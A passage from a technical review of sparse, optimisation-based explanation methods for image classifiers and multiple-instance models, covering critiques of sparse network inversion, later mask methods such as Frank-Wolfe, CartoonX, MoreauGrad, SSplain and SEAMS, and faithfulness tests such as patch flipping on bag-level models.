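On the tissue images, the penalty pulls pixels towards black, although the empty background of a slide is white. The strongest setting for colon tissue darkens each colour value by up to 0.48. For example, a white background pixel, with the value 1 in all three channels, could become grey at 0.52, while a purple pixel in a nucleus, with the values 0.45, 0.30 and 0.60, could become almost black at 0, 0 and 0.12. The nucleus, which may be important evidence, would then lose nearly all its colour, and the background would be the brightest part of the image. Repeating the experiment with a penalty on the distance from white would show how much the results depend on the choice of black.

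### Unequal comparisons

The comparison between plain and sparse inversion does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because Shin and colleagues used different optimisation settings for the two. Plain inversion ran for 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.001 and a momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the long-run step size by ten. With these settings, a steady gradient of 1 would move a pixel from 0 to 1 in about 110 updates, and by about 10 over the full run if its value had no limits. Over a full run of sparse inversion, the same gradient would move the pixel by 0.02, 0.002 and 0.01 on the three datasets.

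Plain inversion therefore follows the gradient 500 to 5,000 times as far. As the example of bag A showed, a search can first improve the ranking of a neglected key instance and later undo the improvement. Plain inversion may have done worse only because it ran too long. A fair comparison would give both versions the same step size, momentum and number of updates, and set $\lambda$ to zero in one of them.

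Shin and colleagues chose the best of five detection thresholds for each model and dataset. Doing this requires labels for individual instances, which a user of the method lacks. The graphs show results for a range of $\lambda$ values, but the paper gives no rule for choosing one without labels.

Each method was scored at its best threshold, but the lowest threshold tried was 0.1, and softmax can push the rescaled attention of a correctly ranked key instance far below that. Plain attention might have scored much higher with a threshold of 0.01, or with a threshold on the raw scores. A measure that depends only on the ranking, such as the area under the ROC curve, would show whether inversion ranks key instances higher or only lifts them over a fixed threshold.

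Baručić and Kybic (2025), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, give some idea of how good the ranking may be without inversion. They trained the attention model on bags of about 100 digits, again with 9 as the positive class. The area under the ROC curve for individual digits was 0.962, so a random 9 outranked a random other digit 96% of the time. They don't specify which score they used for the ranking, but the context suggests that they applied the bag classifier to each digit by itself (the isolation method) rather than using attention.

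Suppose the scores of the 9s and of the other digits follow two bell curves of equal width, and 9s make up 10% of the digits. An area under the ROC curve of 0.962 would then allow an F1 score of about 0.73 at the best threshold, which is near the top of the F1 axis in the plot of Shin and colleagues' digit experiment. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the bags differ in size and the bell curves are an assumption. Still, isolation takes about as much computation as one forward pass, and it would have been a much harder baseline to beat than thresholded attention.

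### Evidence for the authors' explanation

In Shin and colleagues' explanation, attention gives little weight to the less distinctive key instances, and changing the input lets the model recognise them. Their results support the first part. On digits and colon tissue, the maximum model had lower bag accuracy than the attention model but detected key instances better, so accurate bag labels do not guarantee good detection. Baručić and Kybic found something similar with a different instance-scoring model. Its area under the ROC curve for individual digits was 0.984, compared with 0.962 for the attention model, and it was also slightly better at scoring instances on CAMELYON16, a set of lymph node images. It was clearly worse at labelling whole bags of those images, with an area of 0.798 compared with 0.877.

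Baručić and Kybic also varied the share of key instances by removing negative instances from the positive bags of CAMELYON16 and of a set of faces from group photographs, in which the key instances were people under twenty. As the share of key instances rose, the attention model got better at labelling bags and worse at classifying instances. This would be expected if the model needs only a few of the key instances to label a bag, so that training does less to make it learn the rest when there are many. It also suggests that attention works particularly poorly on the colon images, where more than half the instances are key.

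The evidence for the second step is mainly pictures. Shin and colleagues show heatmaps for one digit bag and one colon image. The rescaled attention is concentrated on a few key instances before inversion and spread over more of them afterwards. This fits their explanation, but a higher softmax temperature would also spread attention over more key instances if the model already ranked them highly.

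The published settings make the explanation harder to take literally. Even with the weakest penalty in each range, a pixel would grow stronger only if its gradient exceeded 5 on the digits, 40 on colon tissue and 30 on breast tissue. If the code followed the printed formula, the supporting pixels more plausibly faded slightly less than the others. That might still improve the ranking. Testing this would require comparing the rankings before and after the search with the ranking after uniform darkening.

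Baručić and Kybic addressed the same weakness by changing the training instead of the input. They divided each instance's attention by the highest attention in its bag, and used the result as a provisional label to train the bag classifier on single instances as well. The area under the curve for instances rose from 0.962 to 0.977 on digits and from 0.888 to 0.923 on CAMELYON16, with no loss in the area for bags. The gain on CAMELYON16 is uncertain, since the standard errors of the two values are 0.024 and 0.012. Their method requires retraining the model, whereas inversion works with an existing one, but inversion needs a search for each new image and their method does not.

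### Localisation without a test of faithfulness

The F1 scores measure localisation accuracy, but Shin and colleagues do not test whether the marked instances contributed to the model's prediction. They could have tested this without instance labels by removing the marked patches from each bag, or keeping only those patches, and checking whether the model still classified the bag as positive.

A higher F1 score may even mean a less faithful attribution, because highlighting a tumour patch that contributed little to the model's original prediction still raises the score.

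Attention itself has a related limitation. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) points out that training optimises the attention network only for classifying bags, so a high attention score is not statistical evidence that a patch differs from normal tissue. The score may reflect dataset biases, staining artefacts or effects of the optimisation. The paper proposes testing whether the high-attention patches differ significantly from a representative reference patch. Sparse inversion gets its final scores from the same attention network, so it has the same problem. If the network responds to a stain, the search may strengthen that stain.

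### Later work

The paper by Shin and colleagues doesn't link to any code, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Without the code, it is unclear which threshold rule produced the results.

Later researchers have cited the method without testing it. *Uncertainty Ordinal Multi-Instance Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) summarises it in a review of work on key instances and repeats the explanation that the optimised instances make key instances easier to find. The paper's own method classifies mammograms as normal, benign or cancerous, and selects key instances during training instead. The paper compares this method with an earlier one for ordered classes, but not with inversion.

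The closest thing to a follow-up is *Neural Network Inversion For Key Instance Detection In Multiple Instance Learning*, a master's thesis by Beomjo Shin (신, 2021), the first author of the 2020 paper. It replaces the sparseness penalty with an L2 constraint, which uses squares instead of absolute values, and again reports significantly better key instance detection on an MNIST-based dataset and two sets of tissue images. Since a squared penalty does not produce exact zeros, this result suggests that they are not essential to the improvement.

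Its other implications depend on the form of the constraint, which the paper describes only as "in terms of data". If the constraint penalises the squares of the pixel values, it also darkens the image, and darkening could explain the gain in both studies. If it penalises the squared distance from the original image, it keeps the pixels near their starting values, and an improvement would be evidence that inversion can help without darkening.

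## Sparse explanations by optimisation after 2020

Users of sparse network inversion must choose a penalty weight without knowing how much of a new image it will leave. The remaining pixels may also be scattered instead of forming connected regions, and a slight change to the image or the starting point can change which pixels remain. Later methods address these problems, mostly one at a time and mostly for ordinary image classifiers rather than bag-level models.

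### A limit on the size of the mask

Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, start from the rate-distortion method of 2019, which minimised the distortion of the network's score, $D(s)$, plus an L1 penalty on the mask $s$. They replace the penalty with a limit on the size of the mask:

$$\min_s D(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i s_i\le k,\quad 0\le s_i\le 1$$

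The user now chooses $k$ directly. With $k=100$, the mask can keep 100 pixels in full or 200 at half strength, because $k$ limits the sum of the mask values, not the number of nonzero values. According to Sarpong and Commey, Extremal Perturbations, a successor to Fong and Vedaldi's masks, had already fixed the area of the mask for the same reason.

An ordinary gradient step can produce a mask that breaks the limit, and a further calculation then has to move it back. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm avoids this by moving only between permitted masks:

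1. Compute the derivative of $D$ with respect to each mask value. If it is negative, keeping more of that feature lowers the distortion.
2. Build a target mask $v$ with a 1 at the $k$ most negative derivatives and a 0 everywhere else. If fewer than $k$ derivatives are negative, $v$ has fewer ones.
3. Move a fraction $\eta$ of the way from the current mask to the target: $s^{\text{new}}=s+\eta(v-s)$.

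Of all permitted masks, $v$ is the one that minimises the linear approximation of $D$ around the current mask. Here is one step with five features, $k=2$ and $\eta=0.5$:

| Feature | Current mask | Derivative of $D$ | Target mask | New mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

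The mask values add up to 2 before and after the step. Feature 2 shrinks even though keeping it would lower the distortion, because features 1 and 3 lower it more. Soft-thresholding compares every pixel with the same fixed threshold, whereas here each feature's value depends on the others because their total is fixed. However, the step does not set any new values to zero. It halves features 2 and 4, and feature 5 is zero only because it started there.

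Macdonald and colleagues used a step size of $\eta_t=1/\sqrt{t+1}$ at step $t$ and halved it whenever the distortion failed to fall. They allowed up to 2,000 steps, although the mask they show for a handwritten digit looked the same after 50. Since $D$ is not convex, the search can end at a mask far from the best one.

### Ordering the features

A mask optimised for 100 pixels has low distortion when exactly those pixels are kept, but it does worse than other masks at 50 or 300 pixels. To get a ranking that works at every size, Macdonald and colleagues averaged the masks for several values of $k$. A feature that appears in many masks gets a high score.

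They also optimised the order directly. A permutation matrix $\Pi$ is a square table of zeros with a single 1 in each row and column, and it can record which feature comes first, which comes second, and so on. If $p_k$ is a list of $k$ ones followed by zeros, then $\Pi p_k$ is the mask that keeps the first $k$ features. The best order minimises the average distortion over all the possible cut-offs:

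$$\min_\Pi\;\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}D(\Pi p_k)$$

The method allows fractional entries in the permutation matrix so that it can take gradient steps, but each row and column must still add up to 1. Each Frank-Wolfe step moves towards the permutation that best fits the current gradient, which a standard algorithm can find in time proportional to $n^3$ for $n$ input values. A 784-pixel image of a digit needs a matrix of 614,656 entries, and a colour photograph with 150,528 input values would need almost 23 billion, so features were ordered this way only for digits.

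They repeated the 2019 test with the same networks, restoring the original pixels of 50 digits and 50 photographs in order of relevance. The direct ordering did best overall on digits. On photographs, the average of 15 masks had lower distortion than the 2019 method at every size. Larger masks mostly kept the pixels of smaller ones and added more, so $k$ affects the explanation's size more than which pixels it ranks first.

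### Sparsity in wavelets

A wavelet transform describes an image by patterns of different sizes and positions. In the simplest version, a row of four pixels with the values 6, 6, 2 and 2 becomes four numbers called coefficients: an average of 4, a difference of 2 between each half and that average, and a difference of 0 within each half. Only two of the four are nonzero. In general, a smooth area needs only a few nonzero coefficients, while edges and fine texture need many.

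Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, put the L1 penalty on a mask over the coefficients. Let $h$ be the coefficients of the image, $W$ the operation that turns coefficients back into pixels, and $v$ random noise with the same mean and spread as the coefficients at each scale. Their method, CartoonX, solves

$$\min_{s}\;\mathbb E_v\Big[d\big(f(x),\,f(W(s\odot h+(1-s)\odot v))\big)\Big]+\lambda\lVert s\rVert_1$$

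where $d$ measures the change in the network's output and the mask values lie between 0 and 1. The mask starts with all ones. Each of the 2,000 steps averages the distortion over 64 noise samples, takes a gradient step with Adam and clips the mask to its permitted range. At the end, the method applies the mask to the coefficients of a greyscale copy and turns the result back into an image.

A CartoonX image looks like a simplified version of the original. The penalty is small for large blurred areas and larger for sharp details, so the details that remain should be the ones that affect the network's output. In one example, the network classified a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". The dog looks like a baby in the CartoonX image, and Kolek and colleagues suggest that the network associates diapers with babies, and babies with the man's pose. This reading is plausible, but it depends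 on what a person sees in a blurred picture, and the penalty causes some of the blur.

On 100 random photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, CartoonX reached a low distortion with fewer coefficients than the pixel-based methods needed pixels. The two counts are hard to compare because one coefficient can affect a large area. Kolek and colleagues point out that keeping random coefficients is no more efficient than keeping random pixels. A stricter control would keep the largest coefficients, as image compression does, without using the network.

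CartoonX still has a penalty weight, but varying it changed the pictures less than in the pixel version. Some of CartoonX's explanations were impossible to interpret. It took 45 seconds per image, compared with 34 seconds for the pixel version and half a second for Integrated Gradients.

### MoreauGrad: smoothing the score before differentiating

An imperceptible change to an image can alter a gradient map considerably. Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, address this by replacing the class score $g$ with a smoother function, its Moreau envelope:

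$$g^\rho(x)=\min_{\tilde x}\;g(\tilde x)+\frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2^2$$

Computing the envelope at an image $x$ requires searching for another image $\tilde x$ that is close to $x$ but has a low score. The constant $\rho$ controls how far from $x$ the search can go. If the search returns $\tilde x^*$, the gradient of the envelope is $(x-\tilde x^*)/\rho$, so the explanation is the change the search made to the image, up to a constant factor.

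The method comes with a guarantee. Suppose that adding $\tfrac c2\lVert x\rVert_2^2$ to the score makes it convex, and that $\rho$ is below $1/c$. If the image then changes by at most $\epsilon$, the explanation changes by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\min\{\rho,\;1/c-\rho\}}$$

The S-shaped curve from the first section shows how restrictive the condition can be. At $x=1$, where the curve is saturated, the plain gradient is only 0.066. The smallest suitable $c$ is about 9.6, so $\rho$ must be below 0.104. With $\rho=0.1$, the gradient of the envelope is 0.071, hardly an improvement. With $\rho=1$ it is 0.74, much closer to the input's real effect, but the guarantee no longer applies. For networks that don't meet the condition for any $c$, Zhang and Farnia propose first averaging the score over noisy copies of the image, so that a suitable $c$ exists.

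To get a sparse explanation, they add an L1 penalty on the change to the image, $\lambda\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_1$. The solver is a proximal gradient method, as in sparse network inversion. If $\delta=\tilde x-x$ is the current change and $\gamma$ the step size, one update is

$$\delta^{\text{new}}=S_{\gamma\lambda}\Big(\delta-\gamma\big[\nabla g(x+\delta)+\delta/\rho\big]\Big)$$

The two methods use soft-thresholding for different purposes:

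| | Sparse network inversion | Sparse MoreauGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the search | A more certain prediction | A lower class score |
| L1 penalty on | Pixel values | Changes to pixel values |
| A pixel with no effect | Fades towards black | Keeps its original value |
| Penalty on distance from the original | None | Squared distance |
| Threshold in each update | $\lambda$ as printed | Step size times $\lambda$ |
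| Explanation | New attention scores | The changes themselves |

Penalising the changes avoids the need to treat black as "absent", and it keeps the search from darkening the whole image.

Sparse MoreauGrad does not solve every problem of gradient saliency. For a linear score, it moves each component of the gradient towards zero by $\lambda$, stopping at zero. The two-input unit has the score $2x_1+x_2-2$, so the explanation for every input is $(1.5,0.5)$ with $\lambda=0.5$ and $(0.5,0)$ with $\lambda=1.5$. At $(2,0)$ the second input contributes nothing to the score, but with $\lambda=0.5$ it still gets a third of the first input's attribution.

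Zhang and Farnia also offer a group penalty to avoid scattered dots. It sums the length of the change, $\lVert\delta_G\rVert_2$, over blocks $G$ of neighbouring pixels, and its proximal step shrinks or removes each block as a whole. For example, a two-pixel block with changes 0.3 and 0.4 has length 0.5. A threshold of 0.2 reduces the length to 0.3 and the changes to 0.18 and 0.24, while a threshold of 0.5 or more sets both changes to zero.

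The tests of MoreauGrad used images from CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, with small changes designed to disrupt the explanation. MoreauGrad's maps changed less than those of the other methods, measured by overall distance and by the share of top pixels that stayed the same. The maps looked better as $\rho$ rose from 0 to 1 and worse when it became too large. These tests give little evidence of faithfulness, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

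### SSplain: sparse masks for the eyes of premature infants

Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease of premature infants that can cause blindness. Its signs include widened and twisted blood vessels in the retina. *SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) explains a network that sorts images of the retinal vessels into three levels of severity. A program first separates the vessels from the rest of each photograph, so they appear as bright lines on black.

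For an image $X$ with the label $y$, SSplain looks for a mask $M$ that solves

$$\min_M\;\ell\big(f(X\odot M),y\big)+\lambda\,\nu(M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert M\rVert_0\le\alpha,\quad 0\le M_{ij}\le1$$

Here $\nu(M)$ sums the differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours smooth masks. The term $\lVert M\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero values, so the limit applies to the actual number of nonzero pixels. The mask must also be zero outside the vessels.

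It is hard to meet all these requirements in a single step. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) gives each constraint its own copy of the mask and repeats four operations:

1. Improve the main mask by gradient steps on the loss and the smoothness term, with a pull towards the two copies.
2. Make one copy sparse by keeping the $\alpha$ largest values and setting the rest to zero.
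3. Clip the other copy to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Record how much the copies still differ from the main mask, and use this to correct the next round.

Sunger and colleagues ran 50 rounds per image, with $\alpha$ set to half the number of nonzero pixels. The algorithm returns the main mask, which may not satisfy the limit exactly if the copies still differ.

The SSplain paper compared its method with nine other explainers on 100 test images, by inserting or deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the network's accuracy. SSplain did best on both tests. Its top pixels also formed longer connected stretches of vessel and agreed better with separate measurements of width and curvature, neither of which was part of its objective. It took 30 seconds per image, about as long as LIME, while Extremal Perturbations took 222 seconds.

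Some of this advantage comes from the set-up. Unlike most of the competing methods, SSplain cannot give high scores to the black background, where inserting a pixel changes nothing. SSplain also starts from a mask proportional to each pixel's brightness, which beat a uniform starting mask on every measure, even though the uniform version ran for 400 rounds instead of 50. Comparing SSplain with a ranking of the vessel pixels by brightness alone would show how much the search adds.

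The results were less one-sided on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. SSplain did best when the test inserted pixels, but the simpler methods of blanking out one pixel at a time and multiplying the gradient by the input both did better when the test deleted pixels.

### Sufficient masks in 2026

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, present a method called SEAMS, which learns the size of the mask along with its shape. Each pixel has a positive number $u_i$, and the mask is

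$$M_i=\min\Big\{\alpha\,\frac{u_i}{\operatorname{mean}(u)},\;1\Big\}$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned budget between 0 and 1. Raising one pixel's number raises the mean and so lowers the mask everywhere else, which makes the pixels compete much as they do in a Frank-Wolfe step. The search minimises the squared change in the network's output plus $2\alpha$. The weight of 2 was the same for every network and every type of output, so users do not have to tune it for each image.

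SEAMS fills the removed area with a mixture of a blurred and a heavily distorted copy of the image. The distorted copy disrupts the colours and coarse texture that blur leaves in place. The method also shifts, rotates and recolours the mixed image at every step, so the mask can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

In one test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest with plausible values. With SEAMS, the average probability of the original class was 74.2% and 76.3% on two vision transformers, compared with 56.4% and 58.9% with the best of nine other methods. The test measures something close to what SEAMS optimises, but Extremal Perturbations, which also optimises a mask, reached only 23.7% and 26.2%.

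In a test of stability, masks from five random starts on the same network had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, while masks for two different networks had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.33. Most of the difference between masks for different networks therefore comes from the networks and not from chance in the search. However, masks from the same network still differed somewhat in their exact pixels. After thresholding, the area shared by two such masks was only 52% to 62% of the area they covered together.

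SEAMS has the same drawback for key instance detection as the preservation game. In photographs with several similar objects, such as a basket of strawberries, it tends to keep only one or a few. Trędowicz and colleagues consider this correct, since one strawberry is enough for the prediction. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), which trains a network to produce masks before classification, warns that its masks show what is sufficient for a prediction, not everything that contributed to it.

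### How sparse should an explanation be?

Sunger and colleagues varied the pixel limit from 75% down to 10% of the nonzero pixels. Limits below 50% made the results worse on both the insertion and deletion tests and broke the vessels into shorter pieces.

SEAMS shows a similar effect over time, because its masks get sparser as the search continues. On 100 images, the results after different numbers of steps were:

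| Steps | Seconds per image | Class probability, top 10% kept | Class probability, top 20% kept | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 | 79.6 | 83.4 | 64.9 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 79.7 | 83.9 | 66.5 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 79.6 | 82.7 | 68.5 |
| 500 | 49.4 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 68.3 |

The deletion score averages the class probability as the test removes pixels from least to most relevant, so higher is better in all three columns. When the search ran for 500 steps instead of 200, it took more than twice as long, the probability with 10% of the pixels fell by 6.5 points, and the deletion score did not improve.

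Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the fall to the way the test works. If a mask keeps only 2% of the pixels, a test that keeps the top 10% must choose the other 8% almost arbitrarily. The 2019 rate-distortion method had the same problem on photographs, and it may also explain part of SSplain's decline under strict limits.

So neither experiment proves that sparser explanations are less faithful. A mask is best judged at its own size. A user who needs a complete ranking should combine masks of several sizes or optimise the order itself.

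### Language models and direct search

Gradients are less helpful when a model's answer depends on an image and a text together. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that searches for a mask without gradients. TRACE divides the image into regions and looks for the best set of exactly $k$. It draws many random sets of $k$ regions, runs the model on each, and keeps the sets that give the desired answer the highest probability. Regions that appear often in these sets are more likely to be drawn in the next round. TRACE returns the best set it has tried.

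TRACE was tested on questions about whether an object is in a picture, using cases that two vision-language models had answered wrongly. Showing the models only the selected regions corrected 255 of 270 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The best older method in the comparison corrected 196 and 211, even though it could try masks of many sizes. A small part of the image was therefore usually enough for the right answer in these cases. The results don't establish why the models went wrong on the full image, because the search is given the right answer and can pick any regions that lead to it. TRACE also needs a value of $k$ in advance, and its results vary slightly between runs.

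Choosing the degree of sparsity is also a problem for attribution inside language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) attributes a language model's output to its internal representations and weights instead of its input. The paper compares its method with two older ones, for which separate masks were trained at different levels of sparsity. This took about 50 times as much computation as the paper's own method.

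### When the sparsity comes from the network

A sparse explanation can also result from how the network was trained. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study networks trained on images with small changes designed to cause errors. Plain gradient saliency gives much sparser maps for these networks than for ordinary ones, without any penalty in the explanation method.

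A linear score shows why. If an attacker can change every input by up to $\epsilon$, the score $w^\top x+b$ can fall by at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, which is $3\epsilon$ for the two-input unit with weights 2 and 1. Training against the worst case therefore acts like an L1 penalty on the gradient. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and the permitted change shrinks at suitable rates, training of this kind leads to a classifier that, among the most accurate ones possible, has the smallest combination of average gradient L1 norm and complexity. The proof covers a training objective closely related to adversarial training, but the two are identical only for certain losses.

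The L1 penalty in sparse network inversion makes the altered input sparse even if the network responds to the whole image. In an adversarially trained network, the response depends on fewer pixels at a time, so a sparse map can describe it accurately. To test whether sparsity comes from the penalty or from the network, one can apply the same explanation method with the same settings to a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one, and check whether the sparsity changes.

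## Faithfulness tests on bag-level models, 2022 to 2026

The 2020 experiments did not test whether the patches that sparse network inversion marks had influenced the model's prediction. Since 2022, several groups have run such tests on bag-level models by changing the bag and checking whether the prediction changes as the attribution predicts. None of the studies below included sparse network inversion, but they did test simpler methods with the same purpose, as well as attention scores, which sparse inversion uses for its final result.

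### Removing instances in order

The most common test removes the highest-scoring instances first. If the attribution is faithful, the prediction should fall quickly. Removing the lowest-scoring instances first should leave the prediction intact for a long time. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, combine the two orders in a procedure they call patch flipping:

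1. Score every patch with the attribution method and sort the patches by score.
2. Divide them into 100 groups.
3. Remove the groups one after another, highest scores first, and run the model after each removal.
4. Start again with the full bag and remove the groups with the lowest scores first.
5. Average the outputs of each run and subtract the first average from the second.

If $X_m^{\text{high}}$ is the bag after the removal of the $m$ highest groups and $X_m^{\text{low}}$ the bag after the removal of the $m$ lowest, the result is

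$$\text{SRG}=\frac1{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100}\Big[f(X_m^{\text{low}})-f(X_m^{\text{high}})\Big]$$

SRG stands for symmetric relevance gain. A random order has an SRG of about zero on average, and a higher value means a more faithful attribution. Some researchers instead start with an empty bag and add instances back, highest scores first. For bags, this gives the same results as removing the lowest-scored instances first, but in reverse order, because removing the lowest 90 of 100 groups leaves the same bag as adding back the top 10.

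Bag A from the earlier comparison of methods is small enough for a calculation by hand. Patches 1 and 2 are key instances with evidence of 0.8 and 0.9, and patch 3 is background with no evidence. Their attention scores are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Removing one patch at a time, and counting an empty bag as 0, gives:

| Method | Order, highest first | Output without the top 1, top 2 | Output without the bottom 1, bottom 2 | SRG |
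|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention times evidence | 1, 2, 3 | 0.45, 0 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Isolation | 2, 1, 3 | 0.76, 0 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Gradient saliency | 1, 3, 2 | 0.45, 0.90 | 0.76, 0.80 | 0.07 |

Isolation loses points for ranking patch 2 first, because that patch had little influence in the full bag. Sparse inversion, stopped after 12 updates, ranks the patches in the same order as attention times evidence, so it would also score 0.38.

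### Keeping, labelling and randomising

A simpler version of the test picks a fixed number of top instances. Keeping only these instances shows whether they are enough for the prediction, and removing them shows whether the prediction depends on them. The two results can differ when evidence is redundant, as with the two cancerous patches under the OR rule.

Other tests use artificial bags in which the researchers know the role of every instance. Agreement between the attributions and these known roles measures localisation accuracy, but on artificial data it comes closer to measuring faithfulness. A bag of random digits has no scanner marks for a model to rely on, so a model that labels nearly every bag correctly must be using the digits that decide the label, though perhaps not all of them.

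In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check, which replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and computes the attribution again. If the attribution hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) summarises their finding that saliency methods can be insensitive to the model's weights or to the training labels. The procedure from the first section that highlights the most crowded cell nuclei would fail this check because it ignores the network. Passing the check is weak evidence of faithfulness, since randomising a model's weights will change its attention scores whether or not the original scores were faithful. The check is still in use, for example in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), which compares networks that classify brain tumours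 on MRI scans.

### Why removal works better for bags than for pixels

On an ordinary image, a removal test needs a baseline value to put in the gap. Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into three groups (no lesion, benign and malignant) and tested several saliency methods on 116 scans. They removed patches in order of saliency, in four different ways, and averaged the model's confidence over the run. Lower values are better. Grad-CAM, gradient attention rollout and HiResCAM all combine gradients with values from inside the network:

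| What replaces a removed patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Nothing (the transformer ignores the patch) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When patches were replaced with black, a random order scored almost as well as the best method and better than HiResCAM. The black and white values lay outside the range of the real scans, so the model probably lost confidence because the input looked strange, whichever patches were missing. When the transformer ignored the patches instead, the best methods scored far better than a random order. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking changes with the replacement, but the changes at the top of the table are well within the confidence intervals.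 The stronger finding is that a bad replacement can hide the difference between a good method and chance.

Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, whereas attention gives a single map for all classes. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, while attention from the last layer scored 0.407. Part of the advantage of gradient methods over attention may therefore come from explaining a specific class. The model classified only 57% of the scans correctly, and it is unclear whether the methods would rank in the same order on a more accurate model.

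Other researchers have had the same difficulty. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of image classifiers, reports occlusion-based faithfulness scores that were close to zero and too noisy to distinguish the methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review, warns that filling a patch with zeros or a solid colour creates artefacts that do not look like tissue and distort the result.

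Leaving a patch out of a bag needs no baseline. It is much like letting the transformer ignore a patch, which Poolpol and colleagues considered the most principled method. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that the problem of unfamiliar inputs does not arise for bags.

A model that accepts a bag of ten patches may never have been trained on one that small, if its training slides had thousands. At the last step of patch flipping, the bag is empty and the model receives an array of zeros. Hense and colleagues describe a slide that their model wrongly classified as negative for papillomavirus. The output for the whole slide was close to 0, yet the scores of the single patches were all between 0.95 and 0.97. A single patch seems to be an uninformative input for that model. The early steps of a removal test, which leave most of the bag in place, are therefore more trustworthy than the late ones.

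### Isolation, removal and sampled subsets, 2022

Early and colleagues tested their methods on three datasets with instance labels. The first contains photographs of household objects, each divided into about 30 segments. The second contains bags of about 30 handwritten digits. An 8 without a 9 puts a bag in class 1, and a 9 without an 8 puts it in class 2. Bags with both digits form class 3, and bags with neither form class 0. The third is the set of 100 colon images that Shin and colleagues used in 2020. They trained four types of model ten times on each dataset.

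They measured agreement with the labels by a score that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. An instance that supports the class adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$ if it is in position $i$, so it adds 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. An instance that counts against the class subtracts the same amount. Dividing by the best possible total makes 1 the maximum. For the attention model, the results were:

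| Method | Objects | Digits | Colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Isolation | 0.801 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Removal of one instance | 0.736 | 0.809 | 0.701 |
| Average of isolation and removal | 0.803 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| Sampled subsets | 0.794 | 0.917 | 0.810 |

MILLI, the sampled-subset method, fits a linear model to the outputs for many combinations of instances. It uses the ranking from isolation to decide how often to include each instance. It did best on the digits because a digit's meaning there depends on the others in the bag. An 8 supports class 1 in a bag without a 9, but class 3 in a bag with one.

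On the colon images, instances do not interact, and isolation did best. MILLI worked much like isolation there, because the settings that Early and colleagues chose produced subsets of about two patches from bags of 264. Removing one patch at a time did badly. About 27% of the patches were key instances, so the model still had plenty of evidence for the label after losing one.

These colon results are the closest comparison with the 2020 experiments. They suggest that isolation, which Shin and colleagues did not test, ranks key instances considerably better than attention. However, the two studies prepared the images differently. Early and colleagues cut them along a regular grid, which includes patches without a marked nucleus, and key instances made up a smaller share than the 53.5% in 2020.

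Their averaging over classes is another reason for caution. They scored each method on how well it explained every class, including those the bag did not belong to. Attention produces one ranking for all classes, so if it is right for "positive" it will tend to be wrong for "negative". This also affects their removal test, which compares the fall in the output with the fall for ten random orders. Attention scored 0.005 on the objects and 0.002 on the digits, practically the same as chance, while isolation scored 0.302 and 0.164. The gap could be much smaller for someone who, like Shin and colleagues, only wants to explain positive predictions.

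Their removal test also required too many model runs to be feasible on the colon images, because it removed instances one by one. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues later divided the patches into 100 groups, which makes the test feasible for slides with more than 10,000 patches.

### Relevance propagation, 2024

Hense and colleagues compared layer-wise relevance propagation with attention, isolation and two gradient methods (gradient times input and Integrated Gradients). For the attention model, relevance propagation essentially gives attention times evidence, so these experiments also test that product.

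They used three artificial tasks with handwritten digits:

- **Four classes.** These are the same bags of 8s and 9s that Early and colleagues used.
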